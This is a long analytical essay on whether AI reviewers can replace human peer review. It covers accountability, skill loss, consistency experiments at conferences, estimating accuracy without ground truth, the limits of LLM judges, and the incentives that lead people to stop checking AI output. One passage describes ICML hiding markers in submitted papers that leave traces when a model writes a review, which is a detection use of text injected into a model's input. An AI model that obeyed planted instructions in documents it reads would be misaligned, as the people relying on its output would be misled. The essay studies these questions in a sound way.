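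Part of this case rests on Bhardwaj's claim that current models stitch text together without understanding it. A reader who disagrees, or who expects models to improve, can set that claim aside and still accept his point about responsibility. But human referees are not very accountable either. Dougherty and Kiesler (2026), in *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem*, observe that reviewers often remain anonymous and that hardly anyone reviews or corrects their reviews. An editor who signs a decision letter can answer for the decision whether people or AI wrote the reports. Accountability therefore seems to require one named person who actually checks the AI's recommendation and has the power to reject it, but not a panel of human referees.

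Philosophers disagree about whether trust between accountable people is necessary. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes a widely accepted view that scientists who depend on work they can't inspect must trust the colleagues who did it. On this view, they can place such trust only in agents who can answer for their actions. But AI systems are opaque to everyone, so no colleague can answer for everything a system has learned. If the view is right, it is unclear what entitles scientists to use AI's results.

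Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, argues that they don't need trust of this kind, and offers AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, as a counterexample. Ortmann's conditions are that empirical tests have convincingly established the system's reliability for the task at hand, and that trustworthy researchers ran those tests properly. An editor could meet both conditions for an AI reviewer if competent people had measured how often it misses flaws in the kind of papers she handles. She would still depend on accountable people, but they would be the ones who tested the AI.

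Heidari and Mohseni reply that when an editor relies on a human expert, someone in the scientific community still understands the matter and others can question him. If she relies on an AI whose output nobody understands, the community lacks that understanding. They add that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but that understanding is a separate aim of science. This is a good reply about what science should aim for, but it concedes most of Ortmann's case when an editor only wants to know whether a paper's statistics are right.

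The weaker point in Ortmann's argument is the condition that the tests must fit the task. *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science* (2025) warns that past success does not guarantee future performance, particularly in novel settings, and borrows the philosopher Duede's term "brute inductivism" for inferring reliability from a track record alone. An AI reviewer with an excellent record on clinical trials might fail on a paper that uses a new method, and editors probably want help most with such papers. Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in believing that these systems are reliable, but argues that the principles which entitle them to believe it are philosophically new.

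### Keeping the skills to check

If people stop reviewing papers, they may lose the ability to tell whether an AI reviewer is any good. That would weaken the spot checks a venue relies on to find missed flaws, because finding no failures proves less when the experts notice fewer of them. If experts notice half of the failures, 300 checks that find none rule out a failure rate above 2%. If they are out of practice and notice only a tenth, the same result rules out only a rate above 10%.

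Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people learned to use a new programming library. Those who had AI assistance understood the concepts less well afterwards, were worse at finding bugs, and did not save a significant amount of time. This is only indirect evidence about refereeing, because the participants were learning something new, whereas many referees already have the skill and might lose it more slowly. It bears more directly on the graduate students and postdocs who do much of the reviewing. Heidari and Mohseni want early-career researchers to do the skill-building parts of research without AI until they are competent, and doctoral examinations to include live analyses and critiques of unfamiliar work.

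Exercises like these could maintain the skills without giving human referees a say in real decisions. Students could practise on papers with planted errors and then find out what they had missed, which ordinary refereeing rarely teaches them. Experienced scientists might not put much effort into reviews that changed nothing. A venue might keep them in practice by paying them to do its spot checks, which are useful.

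Heidari and Mohseni argue that delegating judgment to AI differs from earlier cases in which scientists gave up skills. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on, and few researchers do by hand the calculations they leave to statistical software, but the understanding usually passed to other people, such as specialists and toolmakers, whom colleagues could question. Earlier tools also automated particular steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can do every step, including the criticism through which people would otherwise notice its errors.

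They illustrate this with the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s, a computer checked more cases than any person could survey, and mathematicians argued about whether this counted as a proof. Mathematicians came to accept it partly because people had designed the strategy and could understand the program. An AI, however, may produce a proof whose strategy no person has understood.

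The reply is convincing about reviewing, since an AI reviewer would take over criticism, but it doesn't establish which skills a field should keep. Heidari and Mohseni treat understanding as a matter of degree and let each field decide how many unexplained findings it will accept. Losing the ability to recompute percentages by hand would do a field little harm compared with losing the ability to tell whether the pupils who finished a tutoring programme are comparable to those who never started one.

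### Who decides where a field goes

When referees judge a sound paper important, they influence what other researchers work on next. The Scholarly Kitchen's *May the AI Be with Science* (2025) raises the concern that a few language models, each with its own biases, could shape which kinds of research get accepted. Jacobson fears that an AI trained on existing work would overrate papers that build on it and fail to recognize unconventional ideas. Both concerns are about flawed AI. Heidari and Mohseni cite evidence that AI use is associated with a narrower range of research topics, but they accept that more capable systems might correct this narrowing by deliberately varying their assumptions and methods.

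Heidari and Mohseni argue that AI should not have the final say over research agendas, even if it has no biases and knows exactly what people value. Such an AI might choose research questions better than scientists and funders, who seldom ask the people affected. Heidari and Mohseni welcome AI that proposes agendas, but they want people to make the final decision because people work out what they value by deliberating with one another. Similarly, if an AI could predict an election with certainty, citizens would still have to vote, because the result gets its authority from their deliberating and voting.

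Peer review is not much like an election, because an editor and two anonymous referees don't represent the public or even their field, and much of their work is checking whether a paper is correct, which shouldn't be decided by a vote. Heidari and Mohseni say that where people now choose research priorities badly, the remedy is to include more of those affected. By the same reasoning, a journal that wants human direction should perhaps ask more people which sound papers matter, including some who would use the results. Their argument is not a reason for a referee to overrule a more accurate AI about the statistics.

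### What would survive a perfectly reliable AI

Heidari and Mohseni assume that AI is competent, but not that it shares human values. They write that if people could verify that AI shared human values, the instrumental rationale would weaken somewhat, but understanding would be just as valuable for its own sake and just as necessary for self-determination.

Suppose an AI reviewer never made a mistake. An editor would no longer need somebody to answer for wrong verdicts, because there would be none. Authors might still prefer to hear a rejection from a person, but that is a much weaker reason to keep human reviewers. People's ability to check reviews would lose most of its value as a protection against error, but it would keep some value in case the model's owner withdrew it.

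Even if AI judged papers better, people would still want to understand them, and they can't get that understanding from a correct verdict on a paper they haven't read. They would also keep their claim to decide what their field should pursue. Neither reason requires humans to judge whether a paper is correct. Someone has to read and understand the paper, but could do so after the AI had checked it, or even after publication. Having a human reader before publication at least guarantees that one person outside the team has understood each paper. The value of that guarantee depends on how much a person values understanding for its own sake, which experiments on review quality can't settle.

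### Two ways to divide the work

Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, proposes splitting reviewing between humans and AI more sharply than Heidari and Mohseni do. Reviewers used to treat a polished manuscript as a sign of careful research, and he argues that AI has made polish worthless as evidence. He would replace the paper with a 1,500-word brief and an appendix of any length. Human reviewers would judge from the brief whether the pursuit is worthwhile, the approach is convincing and the likely gains justify the effort. Models would recompute the statistics in the appendix, rerun the code and query the data again. The reviewers would see a checklist of the results alongside the brief, and a submission would have to pass both assessments.

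Reading a brief would take people much less time than reading a manuscript. The manuscripts in the study of *Nature*-family papers averaged 8,820 words, about six times the length of a brief. But a brief on the tutoring study could report the average gain in test scores without mentioning the pupils who quit, and a model that recomputed the average would find it correct. Unless the models also criticized the study's design, nobody would notice the flaw.

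Kostakos considers a similar objection, that people would reward an attractive pitch and skip the details. He answers that the claims in the brief must be traceable to a sound appendix, and that rerunning an analysis tests it better than having a tired reviewer skim the methods section. This is a good answer for calculation errors, but not for a correct calculation on the wrong group of pupils. He leaves open who should audit the models.

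Kostakos also claims, without offering evidence, that machines are worst at judging what is worthwhile, but his argument doesn't need this claim. He accepts that a model could choose a field's goals as rationally as people can, but says that the choice depends on values, which belong to the people who must live with the outcomes. Heidari and Mohseni make a similar argument about direction, but they would probably object that a reviewer who has read only the brief can't defend or contest the evidence, so the proposal secures human direction but little human understanding.

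Dougherty and Kiesler consider having machines handle verification while a single human expert judges a paper's significance and guards against the AI's biases. They ask whether a venue would then still need a second and third reviewer. It might not, if we count only the reasons for human judgment that would still hold with a perfectly reliable AI. However, one expert's view of what is significant is a narrow basis for setting a field's direction.

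### What publishers and funders allow

In late 2026 several publishers and funders had stricter rules than any of these proposals, mostly for different reasons. Elsevier, a large scientific publisher, lets referees use AI to improve the language and structure of their reports or to help with a background literature search. Under its *Generative AI policies for journals*, referees may not upload any part of a manuscript to an AI tool. They may use only private tools, which do not keep or learn from what users enter. *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, 2026) explains that the scientific assessment, interpretation and recommendation must remain the referee's own.

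Elsevier's policy cites confidentiality and the risk that AI will reach incorrect, incomplete or biased conclusions. Both reasons could weaken, because a publisher can run a model inside its own secure system and models can become more accurate. Panda quotes Elsevier's head of generative AI policy as saying that the company is already working to build AI into its editorial systems to support reviewers.

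The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* (JCI) and its sister journal *JCI Insight* go further. Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, forbid referees and editors to use AI, even a private or local model, to assess manuscripts, although the journals do use image-checking software on some of them. Besides citing confidentiality, Jackson and colleagues say they want the referee's own opinion, based on firsthand experience, and could run an AI review themselves if they wanted one. This is a sound reason to forbid undisclosed delegation however good AI becomes, because the editor would not be getting what she asked for. It does not rule out an AI review that the journal commissions openly, although the JCI currently chooses not to use those either.

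The US National Institutes of Health prohibits its peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or prepare critiques, according to Mondaq's *ORI's Guidance On AI Misconduct*. The concern is again that reviewers could breach confidentiality.

The publisher Frontiers is more permissive. In *Frontiers launches unique AI practical guidance for researchers, editors, and reviewers* (2026), it advises reviewers to use AI if they can answer yes to four checks covering impact and oversight, policies and governance, permitted inputs, and verification. Otherwise, it advises them to limit AI to low-impact tasks or not use it. The human remains accountable, but a referee who fully verified an AI's assessment would save hardly any time.

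PREreview, a site where researchers publish reviews of preprints, takes a position closer to that of Bhardwaj and of Heidari and Mohseni. Sansing (2026) writes in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* that the site expects people to author all reviews. It also wants reviewers to disclose their use of AI, without punishing them for it. Some reviewers had published reviews that seemed AI-written without declaring it, while others had declared their use properly but posted several reviews in quick succession. Sansing presents the policy as part of a commitment to "our shared humanity", and a more accurate model would give the site no reason to abandon that commitment.

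## Is there a right answer to check a review against?

Every low-effort way of checking an AI review compares it with something. An editor can check a criticism against the paper, which settles the matter if the disputed point is on the page. A venue that spot-checks AI reviews compares them with its experts' opinions, and learns little if the experts are often wrong. For some questions, such as whether a finding is important, it isn't clear that anyone can know the right answer when the venue has to decide.

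### Which criteria have a standard

In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) took ten criteria from thirteen sets of reviewing guidelines. For each criterion, they asked how far a reviewer can establish ground truth (an independent right answer) at the time of the decision.

| Ground truth at decision time | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Relatively reliable: most of the evidence is in the submission | Reporting completeness |
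| Limited: some evidence is available, but the assessment stays incomplete | Technical correctness, adequacy of methods, coverage of the literature, reproducibility, ethics |
| Unavailable: the necessary evidence can't be observed yet | Novelty, significance, fit with the venue, clarity |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a better model can't solve the problem by itself. Models learn to review from past human reviews, which record what referees thought rather than what turned out to be correct, and developers then test the models against more human reviews. This is true of most of the table, but planted errors and Lean proofs supply right answers for part of the "limited" row.

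Some of the labels are open to dispute. Wang and colleagues call ground truth for clarity unavailable because clarity depends on the reader's background, but an editor can ask a few of the journal's readers to summarize the paper's main claim and see whether they understood it. The editor partly decides what fits the venue, so her answer can hardly be wrong in the way a calculation can. A single earlier paper with the same result refutes a claim of novelty, but no search can prove that such a paper doesn't exist.

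The labels also apply to whole criteria, while an editor usually checks single criticisms. A single criticism can be clearly right or wrong even when its criterion, such as soundness, has only limited ground truth. For example, the claim that the tutoring study made no correction for the number of tests is false, because the appendix shows that it did.

*Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work on open research problems, suggests that how often an automated judge agrees with an expert depends on the criterion. Scientists set directions for follow-up research, and the benchmark's developers wrote marking rubrics before the scientists had seen any AI-generated paper. An automated judge then applied the rubrics. Its verdict on whether a paper had followed the direction matched the expert's in all 41 cases. On scientific quality and impact, agreement fell to about 69%, with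 wide margins of error. There is a natural standard for whether a paper followed the direction, because the scientist who set the direction can say what would satisfy it. A mismatch on quality or impact could be the judge's mistake, the expert's mistake or a difference of taste.

### Two committees for the same papers

The NeurIPS conference has twice measured how reliable a standard its own decisions would be for checking reviews. In 2014 its program chairs sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists.

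The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale and did not tell the committees that other people were reviewing the same papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%). If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the first reviews, and these count as agreements. Without them, the disagreement rate is 26.6%.

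Some of these disagreements were matters of taste and others were mistakes. The chairs later showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of the disputed papers and asked what had happened. In 48% of the replies the area chair called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or a close earlier paper that the other had missed. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a statistical model to the 2014 scores. After allowing for some reviewers being harsher than others, they estimated that half of the variation came from opinions particular to one reviewer, but the model can't distinguish taste from error in those opinions.

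How often an AI reviewer's verdicts match the conference's is not a useful measure of its quality, because a program can score well by rejecting everything. In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average, so a program that rejected every paper unread would have matched a committee on 77.3% of them. The second committee, which read the papers, matched the first on 77.0%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0 for the program and about 0.35 for the second committee.

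Even a perfect reviewer would get a mediocre mark. Suppose that every paper has a correct verdict, that both committees are right with the same probability $p$, and that they err independently. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

$$2p(1-p) = 0.23, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx 0.87.$$

A reviewer that never made a mistake would match each committee on only 87% of papers, and on fewer if the committees share some mistakes.

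An AI that matched a committee on more papers than that might be worse. Cortes and Lawrence point out that "consistency does not imply correctness", and give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references. The committees would always agree, and an AI that counted references would match them perfectly. Cortes and Lawrence add that inconsistent mistakes may be better for a conference than consistent ones, because they don't shut out the same kind of paper every year.

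### When the AI is better than the person marking it

Suppose now that every paper does have a correct verdict, sound or flawed. The AI reviewer gets it right 95% of the time and the human checker 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. For every 10,000 papers:

| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 8,075 | 1,425 |
| **AI wrong** | 425 | 75 |

The AI and the human checker disagree on 1,850 papers, or 18.5%, and the AI is right on about 77% of those. A venue that used the checker's verdicts as the answer key would score the AI at 81.5% and the checker at 100%, and would wrongly conclude that the AI was less accurate.

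In general, if the AI is right with probability $a$ and the human with probability $h$, the AI's score is

$$ah + (1-a)(1-h).$$

With this checker, a perfect AI would score 85%, and an AI exactly as good as the checker would score 74.5%. Both scores are too low, and they are too close together, but they are in the right order. If the venue knew that the checker was right 85% of the time, it could solve the formula for $a$ and recover the true 95%.

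That order depends on the reviewers' errors being independent of the checker's. Suppose instead that two AI reviewers, one right 90% of the time and the other 95%, get right everything the checker gets right, and also some papers that he gets wrong. Each differs from the checker only where it is right and he is wrong, so the better reviewer gets the lower mark, 90% against 95%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal happens whenever a judge marks yes-or-no answers from models that are right everywhere the judge is right. They argue that something close to it happens in practice, because a better model tends to get right most of what a weaker one does. When they had Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of a standard multiple-choice test correctly, mark the ten best models on that test, its marks ranked them badly out of order.

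A venue can do better by re-examining the papers on which the AI and the human disagree, which in the example are 18.5% of the total. If an adjudicator settled all of these correctly, and the venue assumed that the AI and the human were right wherever they agreed, it would score the AI at 95.75%. This is slightly too high because both got 75 papers wrong. A real adjudicator will make some mistakes, but her task is easier than a referee's because she has both sets of reasons and may only need to look up the fact on which they differ. She could check whether the tutoring study left out a correction, for example, but if the AI and the human differ over whether tutoring research matters, she can only add a third opinion.

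### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Medical researchers often have to assess a diagnostic test without a perfect test to compare it with. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two imperfect tests can be enough when both are given to two groups with different disease rates. The six unknowns are the disease rate in each group and, for each test, the share of sick people it detects and the share of healthy people it clears. Two tests have four possible combinations of results, which give three independent frequencies in each group, so the two groups together provide the six equations needed to solve for the unknowns.

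Three judges allow a similar calculation on a single group of papers. To keep it short, assume that each judge is equally accurate on sound and flawed papers and does better than chance. Let $a_i$ be judge $i$'s accuracy and $A_{ij}$ the share of papers on which judges $i$ and $j$ agree. If they err independently, the formula for the AI's score can be rearranged as

$$2A_{ij}-1 = (2a_i-1)(2a_j-1).$$

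There is one such equation for each pair of judges, and combining the three gives

$$(2a_1-1)^2 = \frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}.$$

We can calculate the right-hand side without knowing which papers are sound. If the AI agrees with one referee on 81.5% of papers and with another on 77%, and the referees agree with each other on 71%, the right-hand side is $0.63 \times 0.54 / 0.42 = 0.81$. Then $2a_1 - 1 = 0.9$, so the AI is right 95% of the time. The same method puts the referees at 85% and 80%, so the AI is more accurate than either of them.

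The calculation fails badly if the errors are not independent. For example, a copy of the AI could replace the second referee. If the AI is right only 80% of the time, the two copies still always agree, and each agrees with the remaining referee on 71% of papers. The formula then gives an accuracy of 100% for both copies and 71% for the referee, although he is right 85% of the time. Shared mistakes raise the estimated accuracy just as shared correct answers do.

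Real AI reviewers seem worryingly similar to one another, though not identical. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews from ICLR 2026 and found that the AI reviewers agreed with one another excessively, both about the same paper and across papers. A venue that uses this method should therefore not count several language models as several independent judges. Human referees probably share fewer errors with the AI than another language model would.

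Even partial knowledge of a judge's errors can be useful. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate, instead of treating its marks as the truth, and can let those rates differ between kinds of output. Letting the rates differ could matter a lot for peer review, since a judge may be much better at recognizing a bad statistical test than a bad theory.

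None of these methods can create a right answer where there isn't one. If a venue fed three judges' opinions on significance into the formula, it would still get an "accuracy" number for each judge, but that number would only measure how close the judge was to the view the three had in common.

### How far an AI judge can stretch expert labels

Another way to save expert time is to have experts mark a small sample of reviews and a second model, the judge, mark all of them. The judge is biased, but we can measure its bias by comparing its marks with the experts' on the sample. If the judge passes 90% of all the reviews, and on the sample it passes five percentage points more than the experts do, the corrected estimate of the pass rate is 85%. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

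Dorner and colleagues worked out how much expert work it can save. Let $s$ be the correct mark for a review (1 for right, 0 for wrong), let $\tilde{s}$ be the judge's mark, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. However many reviews the judge marks, its help is worth at most multiplying the number of expert marks by

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

They then prove that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging. In that case the factor is at most two, so a judge can at best halve the number of expert marks the venue needs. The result holds under these conditions:

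- The marks are yes or no. (For this particular method, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit when the judge gives probabilities.)
- The experts mark a random sample, and their marks are correct.
- The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average.
- The judge's marks are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model being judged is.

A factor of two is the best case, and the saving is often much smaller. If an AI reviewer is right 95% of the time and a judge is right 85% of the time, with independent errors, then $\rho^2$ is about 0.15 and the judge saves at most 15% of the expert marks. A spot check of 200 papers at five hours each would shrink to about 169 papers, saving roughly 150 of the 1,000 hours. In experiments on two standard tests of language models, Dorner and colleagues found that the factor went above two only when a stronger model judged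 a weaker one. The models are from 2024 and earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used.

A judge can save more when judging is easier than the task itself. If the judge makes a fifth as many mistakes as the model it judges, the limit on the saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of ten. Judging could well be easier than reviewing when it means spotting false alarms, but this is much less likely for missed flaws, which the judge would have to find itself.

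The condition that the experts are correct is a serious problem for peer review. If the experts are right 85% of the time, correcting a judge against their marks gives a good estimate of how often they would approve of the AI's reviews, but not of how often the AI is right. The same limit applies to human judges, as Dorner and colleagues note, so hiring cheaper human checkers to supplement the experts' marks wouldn't avoid it.

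A venue with no expert marks might instead correct the judge for a known bias, such as a preference for longer reviews. King and Worthington allowed for length when they used GPT-5.5 as a judge. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that such a correction can make a judge less accurate. On one set of machine-written summaries, longer ones tended to get higher marks from humans too (a correlation of 0.79), and removing the effect of length made the judge worse at picking out the best. On a set of ranked answers to questions, the judge found 58% of the top two answers before the correction and 52% after it. The correction helped only on a test where human graders did not share the judge's preference for length. So a venue has to know whether longer reviews are better before it can decide whether to correct for length, and it can only learn that from a standard it trusts.

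### Waiting to see how the paper turns out

Later events supply some of the missing answers, and a venue can use them to look back at what each reviewer had written.

Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores from the 2014 conference with the papers' citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores had no detectable correlation with citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were better at recognizing weak papers than at ranking strong ones. Some of the difference may be a statistical artefact, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrower range of scores tends to lower the correlation. Citations are also an imperfect check on reviews because they measure influence, and influential papers can be wrong.

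Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, argues that successful replication is neither necessary nor sufficient for a result to be true, though it seems closer to a test of truth. A real effect can fail to replicate because the new study is too small or measures it badly, and a false one can replicate every time if each study repeats the same mistake. For example, anyone who reran the tutoring study and again left the quitters out of the tutored group's average could find the same gain in test scores, and a reviewer who had objected to the original would look wrong.

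A retraction for error is strong evidence that a paper is flawed, but a paper may remain unretracted just because nobody has examined it closely. Machine learning conferences have no official place to publish critiques of earlier papers. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) proposes a track where researchers could submit critiques of published papers, including their own papers, and the papers' authors would help review the critiques. This would provide more answers to check reviews against, though mostly for papers prominent enough to attract a critic.

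All these answers arrive late. By the time a venue learned how this year's papers had turned out, it would probably have replaced its AI reviewer several times. It could avoid the wait by testing the current model on old papers whose outcomes are already known, but the test is only fair if their flaws became known after the model's training ended. Any one field may have few such papers.

### Signals that stand in for quality

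Nobody can observe a paper's quality directly, so developers of AI reviewers often have them look for features that are supposed to accompany it. One is preregistration, in which researchers publish their planned analysis before collecting data. Hullman examined 23 recent papers on AI and scientific evaluation and found that many, after showing that a model can detect such a feature, too readily claimed that the feature identifies good science.

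She separates two uses of AI. Integrity filtering checks that a paper is what it claims to be, for example that its references exist and its code produces the reported results. Epistemic filtering ranks papers by scientific value, using features such as preregistration or robustness. She thinks current AI is well suited to integrity filtering. In a later post, *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?*, she proposes that venues use validated tools to run such checks themselves and to check proofs and statistics.

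Epistemic filtering is harder to justify. Suppose an AI reviewer reanalyses the tutoring data in 100 reasonable ways and finds a gain in 90 of them. This doesn't mean the finding is 90% likely to be true, because the analyses are not a random sample of anything. Somebody chose them, and if they all leave out the quitters, they are all wrong. Preregistration has the opposite drawback of counting against honest work, because a venue that requires it will favour studies that test a prediction over exploratory ones, which have produced much of the progress in machine learning.

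Whether that is a good trade depends on what people in a field want more of, and no experiment can settle that question. Hullman therefore wants developers to present each signal as a policy that people can contest. At a minimum, they should state what the signal is meant to reveal, what decision it should affect and what has to be true for it to help. They should also say when it would mislead, how reviewers might misread it and how authors might respond.

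She uses a statistical model fitted to psychology studies to show why the target has to be specific. In the model, knowing whether a result was statistically significant, or whether an exact replication had succeeded, helped a decision-maker judge whether the effect was large compared with the noise, but did not help them judge whether it was in the reported direction. A developer who said only that replication indicates "quality" would hide this difference.

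Hullman doesn't think leaving the final decision to a human reviewer solves the problem. If the developers can't explain how a flag should affect the decision, the reviewer is unlikely to know either. Human referees also rely on unstated signals, such as polished prose, so writing down the signals the AI uses would improve on current practice, even if nobody agreed on them.

Wang and colleagues also accept that many judgments have no right answer to check against, and propose limiting the influence of these judgments. Before a judgment could affect the decision, a second person or model would check whether the evidence supports it, whether it interprets the paper correctly and whether the issue is serious enough to justify its effect on the decision. This is less work than a second full review, and it is possible even for novelty, because a reviewer who calls a paper unoriginal can at least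 name the earlier work.

They tried the scheme on one borderline submission. ChatGPT-5.1 wrote a critique, and four people supervised it. All four said supervising was easier than ordinary reviewing. Only two chose to consult the manuscript, though the task included recording important omissions, which is hard to do without reading the paper.

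## Do the people responsible for checking actually check?

In the trial by Wang and colleagues, two of the four people who supervised an AI critique rated the paper without consulting the critique, which the rules allowed. People who receive an AI review decide for themselves how carefully to check it. Checking takes their own time, while most of the harm from a mistake falls on authors and readers. Even a quick check doesn't help if the person responsible has no reason to do it.

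### When checking stops paying

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task himself or hand it to an AI. If he delegates, he chooses how much effort $s$ to spend on checking the result, from 0 (none) to 1 (a full check). If he finds an error, he redoes the work. Compared with accepting the AI's work unread, checking gains him

$$(1-p_a)\,\bigl((b+l)\,p_w - C_w\bigr)\,\varphi(s) - C_v(s).$$

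- $p_a$ is the probability that the AI's work is right, so $1-p_a$ is the probability that there is an error to find.
- $\varphi(s)$ is the probability that the worker notices an error, which rises with his effort.
- $p_w$ is the probability that he gets the task right when he does it himself.
- $b$ is what he gains if the task succeeds, and $l$ is what he loses if it fails.
- $C_w$ is the cost to him of doing the work himself.
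- $C_v(s)$ is the cost to him of checking.

Checking helps only if the AI has made an error and the worker notices it. He then redoes the work at cost $C_w$ and has a probability $p_w$ of turning the failure into a success. A success instead of a failure is worth $b+l$ to him, because he gains the benefit $b$ and avoids the loss $l$. Checking costs him $C_v(s)$ whether or not he finds an error.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with $b=8$, $l=6$, $p_w=0.75$, $C_v(s)=s$ and $\varphi(s)=1-\frac{1}{1+2\alpha s}$, where $\alpha$ is the worker's ability to spot the AI's errors. Take $\alpha=1$, the best checker in their example, and $C_w=2.5$. A full check then costs 40% as much as doing the work and catches two-thirds of the errors. Since $14 \times 0.75 - 2.5 = 8$, the worker's gain is

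$$8\,(1-p_a)\,\varphi(s) - s.$$

Effort is most productive at the start, where $\varphi$ rises by 2 per unit. Each unit there brings in $16(1-p_a)$ and costs 1, which is worth his while only if the AI is wrong more than one time in sixteen. He therefore stops checking once the AI is right more than 93.75% of the time.

The worker's institution has more at stake than he does. In the example, it gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure, and counts only 30% of the worker's costs as its own. The first bit of checking gains the institution $37.5(1-p_a)$ per unit and costs it 0.3, so it wants him to check whenever the AI is right less than 99.2% of the time. The table shows how far apart the worker and the institution are.

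| AI is right | Share of its errors the worker catches | Share the institution wants him to catch |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 58% | 67% |
| 80% | 44% | 67% |
| 90% | 21% | 67% |
| 93.75% | 0% | 64% |
| 95% | 0% | 60% |
| 99% | 0% | 11% |

When the AI is right 95% of the time, the worker catches none of its errors, so 5% of tasks fail. If he checked as hard as the institution wants, 2.75% would fail. Better AI can therefore lead workers to stop checking well before checking stops being useful.

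These figures come from a model, not from data about anyone's behaviour. Huang and colleagues chose the values to make the effects visible, and their default AI is right only 65% of the time, far below the two thresholds. In the model, checkers also never mistake correct work for an error, which real checkers often do. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but the gap between worker and institution appears whenever the institution cares more about errors, relative to the effort of finding them, than the worker does.

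In the worked example, the finished work still improves as the AI does, because the AI's accuracy rises faster than the checking declines, but this isn't guaranteed. Suppose a worker can't spot the AI's errors at all ($\alpha=0$) and can do the task himself with fairly little effort, valued at 1.25. If the AI is right 65% of the time, delegating would save him that effort but add $14 \times 0.10 = 1.40$ in expected losses from failures, so he does the work himself and gets 75% of it right. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating adds only 0.70 in expected losses. He then hands everything over, and the share of correct work drops from 75% to 70%. A referee who reviews competently but can't tell a good AI review from a bad one is in much the same position.

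Huang and colleagues also apply the model to one clinician from a set of recorded diagnoses. On 38 cases, the clinician identified all 14 conditions correctly 44.7% of the time alone and 39.5% of the time with the AI's output, while the AI alone did so 36.8% of the time. Fitting the model to these figures implies that checking took about 62% as long as an unaided diagnosis and caught only 9% of the AI's errors. The difference between 44.7% and 39.5% is two cases, so this is only an illustration, as Huang and colleagues say, but it gives a reason not to judge a check by the time someone spent on it.

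### Reviewers who broke a rule they had accepted

ICML 2026 provides some evidence on what reviewers do when they think nobody is looking. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference's complete ban on language models applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept it. The organizers still caught 506 of these reviewers using a model, in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews the conference received.

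The organizers caught the reviewers by hiding markers in the submitted papers, which left traces in a review if someone had a model write it. A person then inspected every flagged review. The organizers estimated the probability of even one false accusation among all the reviews under the ban at 0.0001. They deleted the reviews that broke the ban and rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of the reviewers, who had been required to review as a condition of submitting. The other 108 reviewers had no such paper under consideration.

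The count is a minimum because reviewers could get round the markers fairly easily. Agarwal and colleagues think the method may have caught only the most careless reviewers, who gave the paper to a model and pasted in its output. In the later survey of ICML reviewers, more than a fifth of those under the ban admitted some use of AI.

People who pass on a model's text unedited probably haven't checked it very carefully, though some of these reviewers may have read the paper and agreed with every word they pasted. The organizers did not judge the quality of the flagged reviews. Only 51 of the 506 reviewers had more than half of their reviews flagged, so most seem to have delegated part of their load and written the rest. They look more like people short of time than people who never meant to review, which fits a model in which workers weigh the effort of each task.

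The reviewers had given their word and risked losing their own papers, a stronger commitment than most journals require of referees. A venue would be unwise to assume that a referee has checked an AI review just because its policy requires a check.

### Four supervisors and one critique

The supervisors in the trial by Wang and colleagues did what the organizers asked, so the trial is evidence about how willing checkers use an AI critique rather than whether people check. They rated a paper that ICLR had rejected in 2025 after its reviewers scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8, on a scale where 6 is just above the threshold for acceptance. The supervisors, three researchers in machine learning or AI security and one doctoral student, read ChatGPT's critique, which carried no score, and gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6.

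All four found this easier than an ordinary review, and three thought it improved their output. The fourth, who had opened the paper, thought it made the output worse and worried that the critique might be biased.

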